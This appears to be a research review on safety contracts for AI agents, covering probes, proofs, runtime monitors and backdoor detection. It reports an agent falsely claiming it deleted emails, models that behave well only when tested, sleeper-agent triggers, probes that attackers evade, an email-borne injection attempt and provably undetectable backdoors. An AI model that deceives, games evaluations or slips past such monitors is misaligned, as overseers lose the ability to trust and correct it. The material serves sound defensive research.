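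The original framework combined two agents by multiplying the probabilities that their contracts hold and the probability of a valid handoff between them, which assumes independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, with fixed rules scoring the results. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Using one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

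Overlapping failures help in a chain where every part has to succeed, because they spoil fewer runs, but they hurt when one part is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer to the email agent, and each reviewer misses 1% of customer records. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss one record in 10,000. If they overlap as much as the failures in the experiment, both miss about 95 in 10,000, so the second reviewer catches only about 5 of the 100 records the first one misses. The agents in the experiment failed far more often than 1% of the time, and the overlap might be different for rarer failures, but a company that multiplies the two rates is assuming the misses are independent without having checked.

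The worst-case formula is safe but often uninformative. For a chain of four parts that each succeed 75% of the time, it gives a guaranteed success rate of zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by counting how often pairs and triples of parts succeed together, then computing the least favourable pattern of failures that fits those counts. On one four-part chain, adding the counts for triples raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%. They warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead, because if the model is slightly wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

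A company that can run the whole chain from start to finish needs none of this, because it can simply count the successes.

### One guarantee for each situation

A single failure rate can hide the cases in which a component does badly. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore divide the conditions of use into situations, such as "rain, at night", and give the component a separate guarantee for each. They tested this on a vision model that detects people and vehicles in photographs taken from cars.

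| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate for fog is a little above 5 out of 22 because the method starts from a neutral guess that counts as one success and one failure. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even the top of that range is well below the overall rate. Readers couldn't tell this from the overall figure, which looks very precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people.

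To get an overall guarantee, Herd and colleagues weight each situation's guarantee by how often they believe the situation occurs. Suppose the email model misses 0.05% of the records in ordinary drafts and 1% of those in drafts that quote a forwarded spreadsheet. If 5% of the drafts with records quote a spreadsheet, the overall miss rate is just under 0.1%. If a new sales team raises that share to 50%, the miss rate rises to about 0.5%. The company can calculate the new rate without testing the model again.

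Giving each situation its own guarantee requires more testing, because each needs enough cases of its own. The system must also detect which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the guarantee for fog became too optimistic. They have so far applied the method only to single components and leave combining several contracts to future work.

### Measuring a probe's miss rate

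Interpretability could supply the probability by measurement. Suppose the company trains a probe on layer 20 to detect customer records, and the gate holds any draft on which the probe fires. The company tests the probe on 3,000 drafts that contain records, and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when m is 0.1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a miss give a limit of 3/n. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

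Only drafts that contain records count toward the 3,000, because the probe can't miss a record in a draft without one. The cases must also be independent draws from the distribution specified in the contract. If the company made them by filling 30 templates with 100 account numbers each, and the probe's success depends mostly on the template, the company has closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000, and the limit is about 9.5%.

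Suppose the agent writes 10,000 drafts a day and 200 of them contain records. At a miss rate of 0.1%, one record gets past the probe every five days on average. The risk also builds up over the steps of a long task. If the probe fires on 1% of the other drafts, the gate holds back 98 harmless emails a day, so the contract should limit the false alarm rate too.

Deception is a much harder target. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known set of deception probes in 2025. To train one, they had a model state true facts under instructions to be either honest or dishonest, then fitted a linear classifier to the difference in its activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports reproducing their results on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using short role-playing scenarios. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026)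 trained newer probes for agents that use simulated email, shopping and payment services. Their "falsification" probe targets false claims about what the agent has done. In one case, an agent used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted everything it should.

The area under the curve (AUROC) in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

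| Test | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.963 | 86.7% | – | – |
| Agents, false claims only | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Agents, all types of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe has the highest AUROC in the table but catches fewer than one in five false reports at the strictest setting. A gate has to use a single threshold, so the relevant figure for a contract is the recall at that threshold, not AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

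The 100% detection rate comes from only 37 runs, so by the same calculation as before, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.8%. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn, and their agents' runs average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently at 5% per turn, about 56% of honest 16-turn runs would set off at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure, but they would still interrupt far more than 5% of honest runs.

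Zhang and colleagues trained this probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a separate open-weight model, as it processed transcripts of Google's Gemini models. This approach is useful for a company that has no access to the agent's weights. But it supports a contract for an outside monitor and provides no direct evidence about what happens inside the agent.

The company can make as many drafts containing customer records as it likes, but it can't do the same for strategic deception, because researchers lack clear examples of it, as Smith and colleagues pointed out. Nobody can measure a miss rate of 0.1% without about 3,000 genuine cases, however good the probe is.

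### Proving an average

A proof can supply the probability without any sampling error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLPs, to output the largest of K numbers, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, few enough to test, but with 20 numbers there are more than 10³⁶. A shorter proof has to use what researchers know about the mechanism, which is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can cover a group of sequences at once by checking whether the model would still output the largest number if the other numbers interfered as much as possible. If that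 check fails, the proof counts the whole group as errors, although the model may get many of them right. The resulting lower bound is valid but below the model's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter ones. This suggests a way to grade an interpretation. If it describes what the model does, it should shorten a proof without making the limit much looser.

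The main obstacle they found was unstructured noise. An interpretation describes a model's weights as a simple pattern plus small leftovers. If 100 leftovers of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for a total of 1. Each later step of the calculation then has to allow for the exaggerated error from the step before. A large model has many more steps, so the proven limit on the error may become too loose to be useful long before the proof reaches the output.

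The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, responds to this problem by no longer requiring proof. Its "heuristic explanations" are allowed to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. A heuristic explanation would estimate the total of the leftovers at about 0.1. This estimate is far more useful than the proven limit, but it can be wrong if the leftovers are related in a way nobody has noticed.

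Such explanations need a test of quality, since checking would no longer reject a false one as it does a false proof. In 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC described a candidate called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the model's behaviour given the explanation, both measured in bits. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. If each answer looks like a coin toss, that is 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that contains 100 bits of surprise and makes each correct answer 99% likely leaves about 15 bits, for a total of 115. A list of the 1,000 answers would explain them perfectly but would contain 1,000 bits of surprise, so the total would still be 1,000.

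Both programmes have since reported progress on small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, extended the compact-proof approach to the MLP of a model that does modular addition. At ARC, Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a random sample, which is the most important number for a safety contract. In small language models, methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output.

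A compact proof has a 100% confidence level, but it covers only one input distribution. That distribution was easy to define for the models Gross and colleagues studied because every sequence of numbers was equally likely, but no one has a formula for the distribution of emails a model will receive next month.

### When the distribution changes

Critics of probabilistic contracts point out that deployment is never quite like the test. Customers adopt new software, the company enters new markets, and a miss rate measured on last year's drafts may no longer apply. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their certificate to a specified distribution of tasks, specified model versions and a specified way of connecting the agents.

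Good evidence supports the objection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions either as ordinary assistants or as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

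In one test of what the probes were detecting instead of truth, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong answers as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

These tests are somewhat unfair to a deception probe. A model that plays a flat-earther on request is not obviously deceiving anyone, but von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The model would also rarely give the true answers in the second arrangement while playing that role. Still, a company that had based a contract on the 0.862 would have been relying on a feature of the test prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that separate truth from obedience, and it scored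 0.980 and 0.976 in the two arrangements. Those scores are encouraging, although they designed the probe with these weaknesses in mind and expect others to exist.

A contract can allow for some change if its assumption limits that change. If no kind of draft becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the miss rate can't grow more than tenfold, so 0.1% becomes at most 1%. Bensalem and colleagues similarly propose "robust" contracts, whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the assumption fails. They admit that this requires a measure of distance between behaviours, and that nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of text. The tenfold limit has a similar weakness, because a kind of draft that never occurred in the test exceeds it the first time it appears.

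No limit of this sort helps against someone who chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds a way of writing account numbers that the probe misses can use it in every email, which makes the miss rate on those emails 100%. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test causes the same problem, because its failures are missing from the sample the company used to estimate the rate.

If changes are slower and not malicious, the company can keep measuring. With 200 drafts that contain records each day, it would collect 3,000 new cases in 15 days. But to find the cases the probe missed, someone would have to check all 150,000 drafts the agent wrote in that time.

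## The case for keeping internals out of the contract

A company that has to keep rechecking a probe might ask why its safety argument should include the probe at all. The gate receives a draft and a flag. If every draft with a customer record is flagged, the gate works equally well whether the model relies on a direction in layer 20 or on something nobody has found. Some engineers therefore hold that a contract should describe only a component's inputs and outputs, and let the supplier decide how the component meets it.

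Contract theory gives some support for keeping internals out of the contract. Adding a clause about a direction at layer 20 to the model's guarantee makes the set G smaller, so fewer models implement the contract. A new model that flagged every record but lacked that direction would fail, although the difference would not affect any other part of the agent.

### Contracts for regions of the input

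*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) presents contracts of this kind for a car with automatic emergency braking. The car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The paper separates the brakes and vehicle from the network that classifies camera images. The first contract assumes that the network outputs "red" and guarantees that the car stops within three seconds. Engineers can verify this contract by standard methods.

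The second contract has to state when the network outputs "red", and no one has an exact rule for which images show a red light. The team's answer was to group training images that are close together and share a correct label. Each group has a centre c and a radius r, and a verifier tries to prove that

|x − c| < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c)

for every image x. The network's contract consists of all the regions for which the proof succeeds, and it doesn't mention a single neuron.

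They had already tried this on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these the network always gives the right instruction, and in the other 52 it never gives certain wrong ones. The weaker result can be enough. For example, a car can tolerate a network that mistakes a green light for yellow, but not one that mistakes red for green.

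The regions cover only a small part of what a camera can record. The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits. If an image showing a red light falls outside every region, nothing guarantees the output "red", and the contract for the brakes is never triggered. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore call for guards that detect such inputs while the car is running and take a fail-safe action.

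### Treating the network as unknown

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) goes further and leaves the network out of the analysis. It computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. "Weakest" means that the system is safe with every network that meets the assumption and unsafe with every network that violates it.

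Their case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that looks at a picture of a taxiway and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses the estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version, the team divided both distance and angle into three bands, which gives nine possible estimates. The method then has five steps:

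1. Check that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining failures are due to perception.
2. Let the estimates take any value at any moment, and find every sequence of events that ends in a failure.
3. Work backward from each failure to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbid that estimate at that point. The network can't stop the aircraft from moving, so only estimates can be forbidden.
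4. Merge all histories that look the same to a monitor, and forbid the merged history if any of them ends in a failure.
5. Keep every sequence of estimates that is left, including those the system could never produce.

The result allows many mistakes. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing along it. The network's estimate may be correct, or it may place the aircraft left of the line and heading right, or right of the line and heading left. The controller goes straight in all three cases, so the aircraft stays on the line even if the network repeats the same wrong estimate forever. The team also derived requirements for single images. When the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, including two wrong ones, because all three make the controller turn left. These requirements give developers a more useful target than accuracy,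 which counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

The assumptions were also small. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Nobody has shown that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible. They propose a runtime monitor that aborts the operation when an estimate violates the assumption. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either safety rule in their model. But the longer the aircraft operates, the closer the probability of an abort gets to 1, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. This approach also assumes the aircraft can stop safely, which is reasonable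 on a taxiway but not in the air.

Surprisingly, such a monitor works even though it receives only the estimates and not the aircraft's true position. It seems to work because its seven states match the seven combinations of position and angle that the aircraft can safely reach. In the model of the aircraft's movement, the starting point is known and each command moves the aircraft in one fixed way, so the monitor can track the true position from the commands that the estimates trigger. The guarantee therefore depends on that model. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could make the aircraft's true position differ from the one the monitor tracks.

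The email agent has no equivalent of this calculation, because a monitor that sees only flags can't determine what a draft contains. The flags alone can guarantee that no record leaks only if the model flags every draft, in which case the agent never sends anything. A useful monitor has to read the drafts and needs its own way of recognising a customer record.

### Proofs for each action

An alternative is to check what the agent does with its tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof must establish, checks it, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily without anyone having to trust or inspect the agent.

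In their running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. In an illustrative session, it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then tries to send the passport to a different address, as an email told it to. The Airlock rejects this call because the address is not the consulate's, and it doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack.

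Let s be the state of the contract's records, v the part of it that the agent can see, and C the set of states that respect the contract. Write D(i, s, s′) if a call with input i that starts in s could pass through s′, according to the tool's description. For every active state s in C that is consistent with v, the agent has to prove that

some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) lies in C

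The second half is the requirement. The first half rules out calls that the tool's description doesn't cover. For those calls, the second half would be trivially true, like the vendor's contract that assumed there were no customer records.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. But they stress that a proof relies on a formal description of the tools and records, and cannot show that this description matches reality. To get from the records to the world, they need three further conditions:

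- Fidelity: the records remain a valid description of what has happened. A payment recorded as within budget doesn't show that the service charged no extra fee.
- Adequacy: whenever a valid description respects the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended. A contract that omits an important constraint fails this condition even if its records are perfect.
- Isolation: the agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

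The company could use this scheme to forbid any outgoing message that contains an account number from its database. A text search can check for this, so the contract needs no flag from the model. But a draft that describes a customer's debts without giving the account number would pass, which is a failure of adequacy. For judgments that no formula captures, such as the hotel ratings, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The company could appoint an expert on customer records, but then the expert's mistakes would count as correct by definition, and the parties would again have to decide how far to trust a neural network.

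### The argument from change

The most practical reason to leave out internals is that developers keep retraining their models. A new version may behave the same way but work differently inside, so a clause about a direction could stop holding while the contract for the flags still holds. Retraining changes M, so the company has to check both again. It can recheck the flags by running its old drafts through the new model and counting how many it flags, but the layer-20 clause may no longer refer to anything.

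Several recent studies measured how well internal findings survive retraining. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. He applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a "distilled" reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on a stronger model's output. He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor.

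| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled model | Rotation | AUROC on chat model | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The probes kept most of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, even though the directions had moved a long way. Under simple assumptions, a probe should keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation after a 30° rotation. At the angles Tsatsos measured for the distilled models, the prediction was 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe measures activations along only one direction, so changes at right angles to it don't affect the score. Part of the rotation may have come from such changes.

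However, a contract needs a threshold, and the thresholds did less well. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes gave false alarms 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Retraining preserved the ranking of prompts, but the gate would have held back many more harmless drafts.

Lighter retraining seems to disturb probes less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 models, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. New probes trained on these models pointed in nearly the same direction as the original probe, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, or an angle of about 14°. For one persona, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically.

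Features look less stable. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary of features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.960 to those of the original model, but the similarity of their feature descriptions had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the feature similarity was 0.874. Part of the drop may come from the dictionary, because each feature reads zero until it passes a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off.

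The damage may be uneven. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of its features, so a clause about one of the others might have survived. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that changes in existing features explain fine-tuning better than new features do. According to Tsatsos, they found that base-model features stay relevant in chat models but activate in different patterns. Developers can also train for stability. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes experiments with CLIP, the image and caption model, in which penalising departures from the original kept the overall geometry of the activations almost unchanged, though individual features could still change.

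The evidence on circuits is thinner and mixed. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues in which the same components kept track of entities before and after fine-tuning. But *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests and found that the method changed how the models computed a refusal. Training on written reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models tested.

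A probe can also remain accurate across models without providing any information about the mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model carries a digit in arithmetic. The probes were similarly accurate across differently trained models, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended.

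How soon an internal clause expires depends on how exact it is, so these results don't fully support the claim that internal clauses expire quickly. A clause that only requires drafts with records to score higher than others could outlast several versions of the model, but one with a fixed threshold may need adjusting for each version. The exhaustive claim from the template example would probably expire first, because it gave a range for every activation in layer 20. The argument from change also requires that the models' behaviour stayed the same, which few of these studies measured. Blackwell's blog post *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* reports that the size of the internal change did not predict the size of the output change in four small fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter model. That fits the argument, but four cases are very few.

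### Internal findings as evidence

Critics of the view point out that someone still has to show that the model meets its contract, and behavioural tests cannot cover rare inputs. Tsatsos describes an extreme example from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. Such a model would pass any set of tests that didn't include the trigger. The team detected the trigger from a single direction in the activations. Such directions also worked for models with other hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model.

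Defenders can reply that monitors and the Airlock check every action, including actions on inputs that nobody foresaw. This reply is good when a program can recognise the violation at the boundary, such as a payment over budget or a passport sent to the wrong address, but weak for a customer record in an unusual form, where the company would most like to know how the model recognises records.

Even so, the contract can leave out internals. Gopinath and colleagues used a pattern of active neurons as a step in their proof, but the property they proved did not mention it. In the same way, the company can use the detection and flagging contracts to argue that the model flags every record, then give the gate only that conclusion. If retraining destroys the layer-20 direction, the contract and the gate's design can stay as they are. This answers most of the argument from change, though the company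 still needs a new argument that the model flags every record.

### When the gate reads layer 20

The line between internals and outputs also depends on how engineers connect the system. Suppose the company changes the gate so that it measures layer 20 along the team's direction and holds any draft that reaches a threshold t. The activation is now part of the interface, because another component reads it. The model's contract has to mention it:

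- **Assumption:** the thread is in English and at most 8,000 tokens long.
- **Guarantee:** if the draft contains a customer record, the measurement is at least t.

This is the detection contract from the layer-20 example, with the threshold made explicit. It was no use to the old gate without the flagging contract, which the new gate doesn't need because it doesn't read the flag. It also doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction, as long as the measurement is high whenever there is a record. A probe like the one for carried digits, which was accurate even though its direction failed to steer the model, would be acceptable here but weak evidence about what the model will write.

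Once the layer, direction, scale and threshold are part of the specification, the company is less free to change models, because a better model with a rotated direction may not meet it. A sensible remedy is for the supplier to package the probe with the model and send the gate only a verdict. The supplier can then refit the probe after every retraining without the gate's designers having to know.

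The verdict would need a careful definition. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that an interface between a neural network and conventional software should define, as well as a format, what the output means, how uncertain it is, when it is reliable, and how the component reports that it doesn't know. For the email agent, this might mean adding a third verdict, "unable to tell", for a thread in French.

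A finding about layer 20 can therefore have three different roles:

| Role | How the company uses the finding | What it has to establish | What happens after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause of the contract | Requires every model it installs to have the direction | That the direction is active whenever the assumption holds and the draft contains a record | A new model without the direction can't replace the old one |
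| Evidence that the contract is met | Argues from the direction to the flag | That records activate the direction and the direction produces the flag | The contract stays the same, but the company needs new evidence |
| Signal between components | Has the gate read the direction | That the measurement is accurate at the gate's threshold | The supplier must check the signal again and perhaps refit it |

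Every signal needs a clause that guarantees the measurement, because the gate relies on it. The case for keeping internals out of the contract is therefore strongest for clauses about activations that no other component reads.

If the company keeps the flag and adds the layer-20 reading as a backup, the backup will catch records where the direction is active but the model fails to write the flag. When the direction is inactive, the backup misses the record, and the flag is probably missing too. The stronger the evidence that the direction produces the flag, the less the company can expect the two checks to fail independently.

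## Whether the absence of a representation can be shown

A high layer-20 reading is useful to the gate, but a global invariant requires a guarantee that something is absent on every input. The argument for "no deceptive goal" had three premises: the list of features is complete, its labels stay correct on unfamiliar inputs, and deception requires a feature or circuit of the kind the researchers looked for. There is now some evidence on each premise, most of it unfavourable.

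### What a feature dictionary leaves out

The usual tool for compiling the list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the second network that Chopra used to describe activations as a few entries from a long dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how it works. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and record its activations h at one point in the network. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero. A decoder assigns a direction to each position in z, multiplies each direction by the number at its position, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

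‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average over the text. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which discourages the encoder from using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The decoder's directions are the dictionary. To label an entry, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly.

The reconstruction is never perfect. The usual measure of the gap is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary fails to explain, and the overall figure can be flattering. The dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explain 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model. But one direction in that model carries enormous values. Let w be the share of the variance along that direction, u₁ the unexplained share along it, and u₂ the unexplained share everywhere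 else. The overall unexplained share is then

u = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

The dominant direction holds about 99.9% of the variance and is easy to reconstruct, so errors elsewhere barely affect the overall figure. Outside that direction, the dictionaries leave 33.0% of the variance unexplained. Across the models in the paper, standard dictionaries that use 64 entries at a time leave 12% to 33% of that variance unexplained.

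The pattern is similar in other models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that Google's published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B leave 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The paper measured this on its own task prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for Qwen.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found reasons to doubt that the remainder is just noise or that a larger dictionary would eventually cover it, either of which would make it matter less. They split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activations and a part that it can't. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries with the same sparsity grew by several orders of magnitude. A new dictionary trained on that part alone fitted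 it poorly, and its entries were harder to interpret. Yet leaving that part out made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to its size. The dictionaries are old by now, and the team only assumed that the flat trend continues at larger sizes, but the recent figures don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

Researchers can keep whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct as an extra term, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did, so that inserting the dictionary leaves the model's output unchanged. The dictionary's features and this term together account for every activation, but the term has no label and could contain almost anything.

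### Behaviour that the text never triggers

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would be complete only for the text the researchers used. Suppose the email model has a hidden behaviour that begins when a thread mentions a particular merger, and the state that drives it has its own direction in the activations. If no text in the collection mentions the merger, the hidden state contributes nothing to the recorded activations. A dictionary entry for it would not reduce the reconstruction error, so training would not favour adding one. The dictionary could therefore reach zero error on the recorded activations without an entry for the hidden state.

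Rare features have a milder version of the same problem. Engels and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues, who found that how often a city, an animal or a chemical element occurs in the text predicts whether a dictionary learns a feature for it.

The dictionary might still contain an entry for deception in general, since ordinary text often describes people lying, but an honest model would have that entry too. The dishonest model differs in the connection between the merger and the behaviour, and the recorded activations don't show that connection.

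A search can also miss a representation when two features are always active together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Suppose that in all the recorded text, the model represents "do what the user wants" and "earn the user's trust for later" at the same time. A dictionary can describe both with one entry, which researchers would probably label "helpfulness". The two features would stop being active together only on an input where the model no longer needed the user's trust.

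Researchers can reduce these gaps by recording activations on a wider range of text, including text designed to provoke bad behaviour. But they can't include triggers they haven't thought of, and the invariant was supposed to cover inputs that contain them.

### Labels and necessity

The premise about labels can fail even on familiar text. Barez and colleagues list "feature absorption" among the standard faults of SAEs, where a general feature is inactive in certain cases because a more specific feature is active instead. The email model's dictionary might have an entry labelled "customer's bank details" that stays at zero for the company's largest customer, because that customer has its own entry. Someone who sees the general entry at zero would wrongly conclude that the draft contains no bank details. An absence claim depends on such zeros, so absorption weakens it more than it weakens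 a claim that something is present.

The necessity premise was already in doubt because features that look harmless can combine into deception. The 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the same objection. It also quotes a point by Hubinger that is harder to answer, which is that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for seizing it. It may only have learned that obeying an overseer is a good way to gain influence. Researchers who inspected its activations on ordinary inputs would find no plan because none would exist yet. The model could still form one later, using abilities the researchers had already listed under harmless-sounding labels.

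### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Researchers could try to avoid the dependence on text by examining the weights directly, since any mechanism for the hidden behaviour must be there whether or not an input triggers it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this can fail for some networks. Their backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in time polynomial in the classifier's size can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

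| What the tester has | Classifiers covered | What the tester can't do efficiently | Hardness assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from the original classifier and the backdoored one | Any | Find a single input on which the two differ | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| All the weights and the training data | Those trained with random Fourier features | Tell whether there is a backdoor | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
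| All the weights | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Tell whether there is a backdoor | A problem called Sparse PCA is hard |

The first result covers every classifier but does not apply to a tester who can read the weights. The other two, which are the relevant ones for interpretability, imply that a test that clears 99% of the honest networks of these types also clears almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones. The hardness assumptions are unproven but respectable. For example, the one about Continuous Learning With Errors rests on the difficulty of lattice problems, which cryptographers also rely on.

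These theorems rule out a general method for certifying that a network from an untrusted source has no backdoor. They don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. In the proofs, a malicious trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training and keeps a key, which nobody does in ordinary training. There is no reason to expect an accidental flaw to be hidden so well. The networks are also far simpler than a transformer, and in both constructions where the backdoor can't be detected by reading the weights, the hidden features are random. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors, and they think a backdoor planted by altering the training data would probably be detectable.

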